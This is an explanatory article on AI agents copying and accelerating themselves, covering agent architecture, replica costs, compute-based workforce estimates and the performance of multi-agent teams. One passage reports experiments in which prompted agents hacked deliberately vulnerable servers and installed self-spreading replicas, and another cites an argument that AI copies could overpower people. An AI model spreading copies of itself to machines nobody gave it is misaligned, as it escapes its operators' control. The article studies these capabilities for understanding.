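# Self-copying and self-acceleration as advantages of AI agents over people

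## What it means for an AI agent to copy itself or speed itself up

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking an action with a software tool, reading the result and then taking the next action. Because an agent is software, its operator can run many copies at once and can make each copy work faster with better chips or code. Agents have begun to do some of this themselves. They start other agents to share the work, and they rewrite slow code. In laboratory tests, a few have broken into computers and installed working copies of themselves there. Writers on AI treat copying and speed as advantages over people, since an employer can't duplicate a trained engineer or make her work twice as fast.

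The terms "self-copying" and "self-acceleration" cover very different events, from a customer choosing a faster setting to a program spreading between servers without permission. Telling these events apart requires some knowledge of an agent's parts.

### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units connected to one another. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by over 100 experts, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. The result of that spending is physically a file of weights.

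The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Running a trained model to produce tokens is called inference. Inference takes compute, or processing capacity, which engineers count in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations).

On its own, a model answers one prompt and stops. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, points out in its glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) that a model keeps no memory between calls and can only request a tool, not run it. The harness, the software around the model, supplies the memory and runs the tools. Suppose an agent has to repair a faulty program. The model writes a request to run the program's tests. The harness runs them, adds the output to the model's input and calls the model again. This loop continues until the tests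 pass or the harness stops it.

Some engineers use "harness" only for this loop and "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, while others call everything except the model the harness. The wider meaning suits a discussion of copying, because a model's weights alone, without instructions, tools or memory, are not yet an agent. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, similarly says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

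A model's context is the text it works from at a given moment: the instructions, the session history, the results of tool calls and any notes the harness has fetched from storage. Inference does not change the weights, so whatever an agent finds out on a job exists only in its context or in files it writes. An instance is a running session with its own context. A hundred instances can share one set of weights in the memory of the same machine, so starting another does not require copying the weights. A replica is a separate working installation of the weights and harness on another machine.

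### Why a model copies exactly and a person does not

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton (2023) traces the difference between AI agents and people to a decision about how to build computers. Digital computers keep software separable from hardware, so the same model can run on physically different machines and outlive any of them. This separation requires more energy and precise fabrication. A computer could learn on far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own analogue circuits, as biology does, but its knowledge would then work only on that piece of hardware and would be lost with it. It could pass the knowledge on only by having a younger machine imitate its outputs, a process Hinton calls "slow and painful".

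A language model can be replicated by copying its file of weights or by training a successor on its output, and Hintze (2026) compares the two in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Copying the weights takes few resources and loses nothing. Hintze also trained a successor on samples from one of the smallest available language models. He reports that this took billions of tokens and days of processor time, and the successor still acquired only part of its parent's knowledge.

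People can create new workers only by raising children, which is slow. According to Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, it takes nine months of gestation and then two or even three decades before a child can do productive work, and the first 18 years cost $216,000 to $252,000 in the United States. Copying a digital mind, in Sotala's account, costs nothing beyond access to the hardware that runs it. The hardware is a large exception, since each extra instance occupies chips for as long as it works. Still, the developer pays for a model's learning only once, rather than again for each copy, as a society does for each person.

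Hinton claims that copying also lets thousands of identical models study different data and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. This applies to training, however. Instances at work do not change their weights, and they share information only if the harness passes notes between them.

The same separation of software from hardware lets an operator speed up a model by moving it to faster chips or tuning the code that runs it, whereas a brain runs at the pace of its cells. When comparing an AI agent with a person, the relevant measure is often serial speed, which is how fast one instance gets through steps that must come one after another. Running more instances does not raise it. Given enough chips, a thousand instances can answer a thousand separate questions in roughly the time one takes to answer one, but they cannot finish a proof any sooner if each line depends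 on the line before. Small differences in serial speed still add up. Sotala calculated that a mind with a 10% speed advantage over an otherwise equal mind would gain more than an extra month over a year.

### What people mean by self-copying

Operators do much of the copying themselves, starting more instances of an agent when they have more work to do. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project in which Claude agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety and shared their findings with one another. Staff chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. "Self-copying" is a loose name for such an arrangement, but most of the economic argument about copies doesn't depend on agents copying themselves on their own initiative.

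An agent can also start other instances itself, called sub-agents, if its operator permits it. A sub-agent works on part of a task in a fresh context and returns a result. Hugging Face notes that it can also call further sub-agents. This is now ordinary practice, and Anthropic reports that its agents delegate hours of work to other agents. A sub-agent need not be a copy, since the harness may give the job to a different and cheaper model. Starting a sub-agent does not in itself put it outside the operator's control, because it runs on machines that the operator has provided and can switch off.

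Self-replication in the strict sense means that an agent produces a working copy of itself without human help. Safety researchers worry about copies on machines that nobody gave the agent. A language model cannot normally read its own weights, so it cannot reproduce itself by writing them out. Hintze explains that an agent with a command line and access to the file system can instead copy the file that holds the weights and start a new instance from it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) counts a copy as complete only if it includes the weights, the harness and the prompt. In the paper's experiments, agents broke into deliberately vulnerable servers and set up replicas there, and some of the replicas did the same to the next machine.

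The agents did this because the prompt told them to. Air and colleagues therefore distinguish capability, whether an agent can replicate if it tries, from propensity, whether it tries at all, and their experiments measure only capability. Success in such a test is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do in ordinary use than about what a person with bad intentions could get it to do.

To copy itself, an agent needs access to its weights as much as it needs skill. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and an agent built on one may have the weights on the machine where it works. The weights of most leading commercial models stay on the provider's servers, and customers can use the models only through an online interface. An agent built on one of these models and running on a customer's machine can therefore access its harness but not its weights. Air and colleagues therefore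 had the Claude and GPT models they tested install the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model. Because these agents copied a model other than their own, the result is better evidence of the skills involved than of a commercial model's chances of copying itself off the provider's servers.

An agent can fairly be said to copy itself even though it makes neither the computer nor the electricity that its replica needs. Hintze argues that no known organism would pass a test strict enough to require this. A virus, for example, relies entirely on its host's metabolism. But unlike viruses, exact copies of an agent have no mutations, so a population of them does not evolve by natural selection. Any copies that spread keep the original's abilities and faults.

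### What people mean by self-acceleration

Self-acceleration means that an agent makes itself, the system it runs on, or its successor work faster. The simplest form of acceleration is a setting that hardly involves the agent. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes one that runs the same model with a different inference configuration and produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second, at a higher price. Anthropic states that the model's capabilities do not change. Whoever sends the request chooses the speed, so this is *self*-acceleration only if an operator lets the agent choose and pays the higher price.

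Agents can also improve code, including the code used to train and run AI models. Every instance that uses the improved code benefits. With each release, Anthropic gives its model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Anthropic reports an average speed-up of about 3 times for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. The test measures a skill that self-acceleration would require, but the program Claude speeds up is not the one it runs on.

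AI agents may also help to build a better successor. "Acceleration" then refers to a shorter time between one model and the next rather than more tokens per second, and the instances already at work don't benefit. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and writes of this, "We are not there yet". People at the company still choose most of the goals. Critics doubt the warning that such a system could come soon, as Scientific American reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The "speed explosion" is the further idea that a faster successor would build its own successor faster still, and it depends on separate premises.

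### Where the claim of an advantage comes from

The idea that copying and speed would give AI an advantage over people predates today's AI agents. In 2012, Sotala wrote about the possible advantages of "digital minds", a term he used for both artificial general intelligence and uploads (hypothetical human minds running as software). He sorted these advantages into four categories: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps such as biased reasoning. Speed appears under hardware, as greater serial and parallel processing power, and under self-improvement, where a mind finds faster algorithms for its own operation. Copying appears under co-operation, along with the transfer of skills from one mind to others and the possibility that identical copies without self-interest would work together without conflict.

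The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar list of ten advantages in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the research group AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Two of the ten concern speed directly. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at 120 metres a second or less, while electronic processors can communicate optically at the speed of light. Three more advantages depend on copying: duplicability, the common purpose of a "copy clan", and sharing memories by swapping data files.

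Both lists are based on what computers can do, since neither could draw on observations of a working system. Bostrom's description of duplicability fits language models almost exactly. The comparison of neurons with microprocessors is less useful, because a large language model performs billions of operations for each token, so components that are ten million times faster do not make thought ten million times faster. Sotala's self-improvement items assume a mind that is easy to understand and modify. The inner workings of present models remain poorly understood, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which may be why agents so far work on the software around the model, or on training the next one, rather than edit their own weights by hand. Sotala called how far minds could realise the advantages "an open question", and said that copying would depend on having enough hardware.

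The strongest current version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such a model would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could work alone for days or weeks. The resources used to train it could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the response time of the physical world or of other software might slow it down. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

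This describes a system that Amodei predicts, which he thought might be one or two years away, or possibly much further off. His numbers are looser than they appear when other people quote them. Later in the same essay he imagines 50 million geniuses and AI systems that operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", yet he gives the country only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. It seems best to read the passage as a sketch of a possibility and to check its parts separately, because the number of instances, their speed and their intelligence need not develop at the same time.

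To check these advantages, we first need to ask whether agents can copy and accelerate themselves at all, or whether their operators do it for them. We also need to ask what each additional copy or increase in speed costs, and how much useful work it yields when the copies make the same mistakes and the fast agents have to wait. If the yield is large, we should ask who gains from it: the agents' owners, their customers, the people who used to do the work, or conceivably the agents.

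## How an agent is copied and what a copy costs to run

To run a copy of an agent, a new machine needs the model's weights, inference software and a harness. The copy also needs the original's context if it is to continue the original's work. Engineers set these up whenever they add capacity, but in self-replication tests the agent has to do it without their help. Every step is copying or installing files, so the whole job can take minutes on good equipment, and the lasting cost is the hardware the copy runs on.

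### Setting up a replica

The weights make up almost all of the data. The size of the file is the number of parameters (another name for the weights) times the number of bytes that store each one. A model with 27 billion parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 54 gigabytes (GB), which fits in the memory of a single 80 GB chip such as Nvidia's H100. An operator can halve the file to 27 GB by rounding each parameter to 1 byte, but this makes the copy approximate, usually with a small loss of accuracy. A model with a trillion parameters at 1 byte each takes up 1,000 GB and needs at least 13 such chips for its weights alone.

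A model with 119 billion parameters takes up about 119 GB at 1 byte per parameter, or 952 gigabits at 8 bits per byte. A data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer it in about 95 seconds, while an office connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 2.6 hours. The trillion-parameter model would take 13 minutes on the fast connection and 22 hours on the slow one.

The inference software then loads the weights into the chips' memory, turns incoming text into tokens and carries out the model's calculations. Free packages do this for many open-weight models, but they need drivers that match the chips. If the model is too large for one chip, the software must also split it across several chips connected by fast links.

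The harness is small by comparison, since it is mostly program code, instructions and descriptions of tools. Its files are easy to copy, but a replica may lack the original's permissions and so be able to do less with the same abilities. If the original used an access key to read a company's database, for example, the replica needs the key too, and the database may still block connections from an unfamiliar machine.

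Without the original's context, the copy has the same skills but no information about the job. To restore the context, the operator copies the session text and any files the agent was using, and the server processes the text again. The same weights applied to the same text produce the same internal state, apart from small rounding differences. Processing takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so a history of 100,000 tokens requires about 5.4 quadrillion operations for the 27-billion-parameter model. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second finishes in about 14 seconds.

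Operators don't always hand over the full history. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) describes a talk by Clement Pang, whose system Intent coordinates large numbers of agents. Pang keeps the specification for a job outside any agent's context, where all the agents can read and edit it. When an agent has run for a long time, it can brief a fresh one and stop. A briefing costs less to process than a full history because it is shorter, but the new agent won't know anything the old one left out.

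### Adding an instance to a running server

Starting a new instance on a server that is already running takes almost none of this work, because the instance shares the weights in memory and needs extra memory only for its own context.

That memory can still be large. As a model reads, it calculates a set of numbers for each token and uses them again when it processes later tokens. The server stores these numbers in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating them. Suppose the 27-billion-parameter model has 64 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at 2 bytes each. Each token then takes up about 0.26 megabytes, and 100,000 tokens take up 26 GB, which is all the space the weights leave free on the 80 GB chip. Ignoring the software's working memory, the chip could hold one instance with a context of 100,000 tokens or ten instances with 10,000 each. Ten replicas would need ten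 chips. Some newer models store far less per token, which leaves room for more instances.

Sharing the weights saves time as well as memory. To produce a token, the chip reads the model's weights from its memory, but one read can serve every instance on the chip. An H100 can read 3,350 GB a second, so reading 54 GB of weights takes 16 milliseconds. A lone instance with a short context can therefore produce at most about 62 tokens a second. If ten instances fill the remaining memory, the chip reads all 80 GB for each round of tokens, which takes 24 milliseconds. Each instance slows to about 42 tokens a second, but together they produce about 420, nearly seven times as many as the lone instance.

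An extra instance therefore costs little until the server is full, when the next one requires another chip and another copy of the weights. Long contexts fill the server with fewer instances, because they take up memory and the chip has to read them for every new token. The research institute Epoch AI notes in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* that memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, typically limits how fast a model writes from a long context.

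### Branching one context into several

An operator can also copy an agent's context partway through a job and continue the job in several instances. Suppose an agent has read 50,000 tokens of a company's code and found five possible ways to repair a fault. The operator can start five instances that share this history and instruct each to try a different repair.

Branching also takes less memory than starting five unrelated instances, because the server can store the shared context once. If each branch adds 5,000 tokens, the five branches need memory for 75,000 tokens, or about 20 GB in the example above. Five separate contexts of 55,000 tokens each would need about 72 GB.

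Copying the context does not copy the files the agent was working on. If five instances edit the same folder, they can overwrite one another's changes, so each needs its own copy. The operator can merge the branches afterwards only by having the instances write down their findings for another to read. Each instance also inherits any mistake the agent made before the branch. Pang finds it useful for some agents to have no history. According to Wroblewski, Pang's code-reviewing agents, which never saw the discussion behind a program, regularly spot an option that the original agent missed.

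### How many instances the training compute could run

A developer that has just trained a model has already used a great deal of compute, and a short calculation shows how many instances the same amount could run. For each token it processes, a model multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations per parameter. During training, the algorithm must also work backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to the error, at a cost of about 4 more. With N parameters and D training tokens:

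- Training takes about 6 × N × D operations.
- Inference takes about 2 × N operations per token.
- The training compute could therefore process 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D tokens.

The size of the model cancels out, so it does not affect the number of instances. If a developer doubles the parameters and keeps the training data the same, training takes twice as much compute, and so does running each instance. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters in both formulas, although memory must still hold all the parameters.

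The compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens could process another 45 trillion tokens when running the trained model. An instance running at 10 tokens a second processes about 315 million tokens a year, so the training compute could keep about 143,000 instances running for a year. If training took only 100 days, the same chips could run about 520,000 instances at once, since they would deliver that compute in 100 days instead of a year.

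These figures leave out several things. The 45 trillion tokens have to cover what the instances read, such as files and the results of tool calls, as well as what they write. Chips also tend to do less useful arithmetic in inference than in training, because they spend so much time reading from memory. Epoch AI assumes that inference uses between 5% and 30% of a chip's capacity. If training ran at 40% and inference at 10%, the 143,000 would fall to about 36,000. However, developers now follow the first stage of training with further stages, and the compute used for those could run more instances.

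Amodei's "country of geniuses" has millions of instances working at 10 to 100 times human speed on the resources used to train them. Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, which Epoch estimates is close to the pace of human thought. If the chips that trained a model in 100 days could run a million instances at ten times that speed, the model would have to have been trained on the equivalent of about 290 trillion tokens, about 19 times as many as in the example. That is conceivable for a future model, but it doesn't follow from training being expensive.

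### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a far higher estimate, that the compute used to create the first human-level AI system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. He used the figure to argue that AI systems could outnumber and overpower people without being cleverer than them.

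Karnofsky assumed that this system would arrive around 2036 and would be able to do more or less anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He drew on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the compute such a system might need, partly by comparison with the brain. From its ranges he chose 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running a copy. At those figures, the compute used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years, which he rounded to 300 million.

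That is about 2,200 times the 143,000 in the example. The whole gap comes from the amount of training that Karnofsky's numbers imply for the model's size. A larger training run does not produce more copies if the extra compute goes into a larger model. At 10 tokens a second, a copy that uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per second has about 5 trillion active parameters. Spending 10³⁰ FLOP on training a model of that size would mean processing about 33 quadrillion tokens, which is 2,200 times the 15 trillion in the example.

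That amount is a by-product of Karnofsky combining a figure for training compute with one for running compute, without deriving both from the design of one model. If a developer spent the same 10³⁰ FLOP but kept to 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute, the model would have about 91 trillion parameters. The compute used to train it could run about 17 million instances for a year. This is still a huge workforce, but 18 times smaller than Karnofsky's.

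Karnofsky's total also depends on how much compute he assumed a copy needs to run, which was about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate for that figure alone would reduce his total to about 32 million copies. He noted, however, that using the report's central assumptions throughout would increase his total, which implies that they raise training compute by a larger factor than running compute.

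Readers objected that a developer might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies. Karnofsky answered that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it worked. A developer that owns its chips could also run copies on them after training, although it may want them for its next model.

### Estimates from the chips themselves

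Another estimate starts from the chips a company has. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks that its model GPT-5 could perform. Epoch estimated that the company's inference hardware was equivalent to 480,000 H100 chips, about 44% of its total. At GPT-5's likely cost per token, these could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate, based on the number of messages sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT, was about 20 trillion, and Epoch's final median was 19 trillion.

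Converting tokens into a number of workers was harder. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. But on software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch also divided OpenAI's compute by an estimate of the brain's, which gave only about 100,000 workers. It based its figure of 7 million on the two token methods, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

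A newer Epoch report, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), estimates how many agent sessions the world's AI chips could run continuously, counting hardware built with memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. For leading models, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the number at 33 to 171 million at a time. Li and Bye compare this with the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, because an agent can run for all 168 hours of the week. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

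These figures cover all the hardware, much of which will go to training and experiments. In a separate calculation of revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers, which would support 7 to 34 million agents on leading models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, describes one company running about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its compute. This depends on large efficiency gains before then.

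Few companies say how many agents they run. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The company's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If these agents made all of those decisions, each made one about every 80 seconds. The 30,000 figure excludes agents that Anthropic's customers run, so it shows how many agents the company found a use for on one platform, not how many its chips could support.

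### Why an instance is not one worker

An instance running nonstop at 10 tokens a second produces 864,000 tokens a day. That is equivalent to 3.6 people by Epoch's estimate of thinking speed, but to between a tenth of a person and slightly more than one by the token counts from METR's tasks. On tasks they can perform, the 143,000 instances could thus do the work of anywhere from 15,000 to 510,000 people. Epoch's figures apply only to such tasks, and people still do many that the model cannot, however many tokens it uses.

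An operator may also use many instances for one job, for example by having ten agents attempt a difficult problem and an eleventh pick the best answer. The first AI systems to match human experts may need this extra inference, in which case there would be fewer expert-level workers than instances. Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that additional agents get through many problems faster but soon stop helping with harder ones.

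Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents that Anthropic employees directed interactively ran for six hours for every hour the employees worked. The agent hours include the running time of sub-agents, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, so an agent that starts five sub-agents for an hour adds at least five hours to the total. Waits of more than 30 minutes are left out. About 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for a person's next instruction, so the ratio does not mean that the agents produced six times as much value.

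More instances would not shorten those waits and would give people more to check. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Instead, some employees now spend time building tools to monitor the agents.

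## What many copies can do together

An operator who can run more instances can use them to attempt the same task many times and keep the best result, divide one large task among several agents, or do many unrelated tasks at once. Fifty attempts at a task are nearly worthless unless someone can tell which one succeeded. A team of agents can do much better than a single agent on work that splits into separate parts, but much worse on work that has to be done step by step.

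### Many attempts at one task

Let p be the chance that an agent solves a task in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds in one of every 20 attempts on average, and 50 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92% (1 − 0.95^50). Copies with the same weights and instructions don't all give the same answer, because the inference software usually picks each token at random from those the model scores as likely.

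The 50 copies finish in roughly the time of one attempt, but the operator pays for the compute used by all 50. A single agent that made one attempt after another, stopping at its first success or after 50 attempts, would have the same 92% chance of success and would need only about 18 attempts on average.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a set of real software bugs. A model that fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt fixed 56% with 250 attempts at each, while the best single-attempt system fixed 43%. The bugs differed in difficulty, which limited the gain. If every attempt at every bug had had the same 15.9% chance of success, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, but when that chance is close to zero, no affordable number of copies will help.

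The formula gives the chance that at least one attempt is right, but someone still has to find the right answer. Brown and colleagues note that extra attempts directly improve performance in coding and formal proofs, where a program can check each answer. Without any check, an operator who picks one of the 50 answers at random is right 5% of the time, which is no better than running one copy. An unreliable check helps only partly. If a test passes every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones, then on average it approves 2.5 right answers and about 2.4 wrong ones out of 50 attempts, so nearly half of the approved answers are wrong.

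Another option is to take the copies' most common answer. This works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one, which is unlikely when p is 5% and some wrong answer looks attractive.

### Why identical copies count for less than their number

Voting and averaging work by cancelling out errors, and copies of one model tend to make the same errors. Suppose k copies each estimate some quantity, and the errors of each have variance σ², a measure of how widely they scatter. If the errors are independent, the average of the estimates has variance σ²/k. If the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. The k copies then carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

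k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2 between copies, 100 copies count as about 5 independent ones. Adding thousands more would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or 5 in this case. The formula is only a rough guide for votes, but correlation causes a similar loss there. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of five independent voters is right 68% of the time, compared with 98% for 101 independent voters.

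Even different models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions with a fixed set of answers. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models outvoting better ones may partly explain this gap, but the 87% agreement on wrong answers suggests shared misconceptions. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, which the paper treats as a sign that the group collectively "knows" the answer. That interpretation seems generous, because on a question with four options, at least one of 15 independent random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

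*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. It covered many more models, and the tendency was stronger between more accurate ones. Two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Neither paper measured copies of one model, but copies have the same weights and training, so their errors are probably at least as similar. An operator can reduce the overlap by giving copies different information or by mixing in other models. But if accurate models do converge on the same mistakes, checking one model's answer with another will become less useful as models improve.

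### Many unrelated tasks at once

Copies that work on unrelated tasks don't have to agree on anything or wait for one another, so their total output grows in proportion to their number until the operator runs out of chips, tasks or people to check the results. Most calculations about "digital workers" assume this kind of use.

When copies share errors, their mistakes come in clusters. Suppose a company uses many copies of an AI to review 1,000 contracts and expects a mistake in 1% of them. If the mistakes are independent, there will usually be between 4 and 16. If they have a correlation of 0.2, the average is still 10, but the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 45. Most batches would then contain few mistakes or none, but a few would contain more than a hundred, for example because every copy misreads the same new clause. A firm with many human reviewers is less exposed to this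 because they didn't all learn the job in the same way.

### Dividing one task among several agents

When agents share a task, a lead agent usually splits it into parts, writes instructions for a sub-agent on each part, and combines the results. Writing the instructions uses tokens, several sub-agents may read the same material, and each sub-agent's report leaves out some of what it found.

How much time a team saves depends on its longest subtask. Suppose a lead agent takes 10 steps and four sub-agents take 10, 10, 10 and 40. One agent would need 80 steps to do the work in sequence. The team needs 50, because the lead agent has to wait for the slowest sub-agent, so it finishes only 1.6 times as fast. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) points out that launching more sub-agents does not speed up such an unbalanced job. Splitting the sub-agents' work equally would cut the total to about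 28 steps, but the lead agent's own 10 would remain, an example of the limit known as Amdahl's law.

To measure the time saved in practice, *SwarmBench* (2026) divides the total time of all model and tool calls by the elapsed time. This ratio can overstate the saving, since sub-agents that duplicate one another's work raise the total without producing anything new.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran the broadest controlled comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. Each model worked either alone or in one of four kinds of team, with up to four agents:

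- In an independent team, the agents had no contact, and the system simply joined their outputs together.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent directed the others.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchanged messages.
- A hybrid team had both a lead agent and some direct messages.

The tools, prompts and total compute were the same throughout, so a single agent could take more steps than each member of a team. The table gives the change in average score relative to the single agent.

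| Tasks | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +5.6% |
| Command-line work | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Repairing software | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70.0% | −39.1% |

Working in a team lowered the score by 0.3% on average. The financial tasks divided well, because one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The Minecraft tasks required an agent to craft an object in a few steps that depended on one another. In one example, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third did the crafting, which was the only necessary job. Teams also tended to lower the score when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks, because there was less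 room to improve and co-ordination still took effort.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra computation that co-ordination failures caused. The share of tasks that teams failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. The models date from 2025, and two of the task sets had just 20 tasks per combination. More importantly, the study held compute fixed, whereas an operator who starts more copies normally adds compute. It therefore tested whether a team makes better use of a given amount of compute than one agent working longer, and on most tasks the team didn't.

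Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a case with no such fixed budget. A team of Claude Opus 4 leading cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. For example, the team found all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while a single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed. Running sub-agents and tools in parallel cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

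Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On a related test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens, which fits the modest 9.2% gain that Kim and colleagues found for web research at equal compute. Copies are still useful for processing the extra tokens, because one agent can fit only so much into its context. Anthropic considered most coding tasks less suitable for teams than research, because their parts depend more on one another.

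Developers can also train a lead agent to delegate. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot did this for the "agent swarm" of its model Kimi K2.5. During training, the lead agent received one reward for the result of the task, one for a real speed-up over working in sequence, and one if all its sub-agents finished. Moonshot gradually reduced the last two rewards to zero so that the lead agent could not earn them by starting sub-agents it didn't need. The company has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training, so its results are hard to check.

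Newer models have not removed the trade-off. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), agents built whole software projects, and using sub-agents brought a small gain at several times the cost. With GPT-5.6 Sol, adding one sentence to a single agent's instructions achieved part of that gain at a fraction of the cost. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent worked longer than the team before declaring the job complete. Teams compared better on three hard tasks, where both arrangements ran for up to 20 hours of agent time. At equal cost, the team overtook the single agent late in the run, unless the team's code broke. Teams seem to gain partly from checking their own work and from starting with an empty context, and a single agent can do both.

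Adding agents also has limits. In 1975 the computer scientist Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because more people have to keep one another informed. Eight workers form 28 pairs, and 64 form 2,016. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) looked for a similar effect in agents that develop applications, and found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. Total token use rose throughout as agents were added, and the measure does not cover how fast or how well the teams worked. The result suggests when co-ordination starts to take up a growing share of each agent's effort.

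### The port of Bun

A project in May 2026 used many more than eight agents. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a popular set of tools for running JavaScript programs, wanted to rewrite its 535,496 lines of code in another programming language. The code was in Zig, in which programmers manage memory by hand, and he wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that one engineer completed the rewrite in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows and up to 64 instances of Claude at a time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

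Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns from Zig to Rust, then had it write the conclusions into a guide. Other instances worked out when each piece of data should be released from memory and recorded this in a second file. After a trial on three files, the workflow ran on all 1,448. For each one, an instance wrote the translation, two more looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

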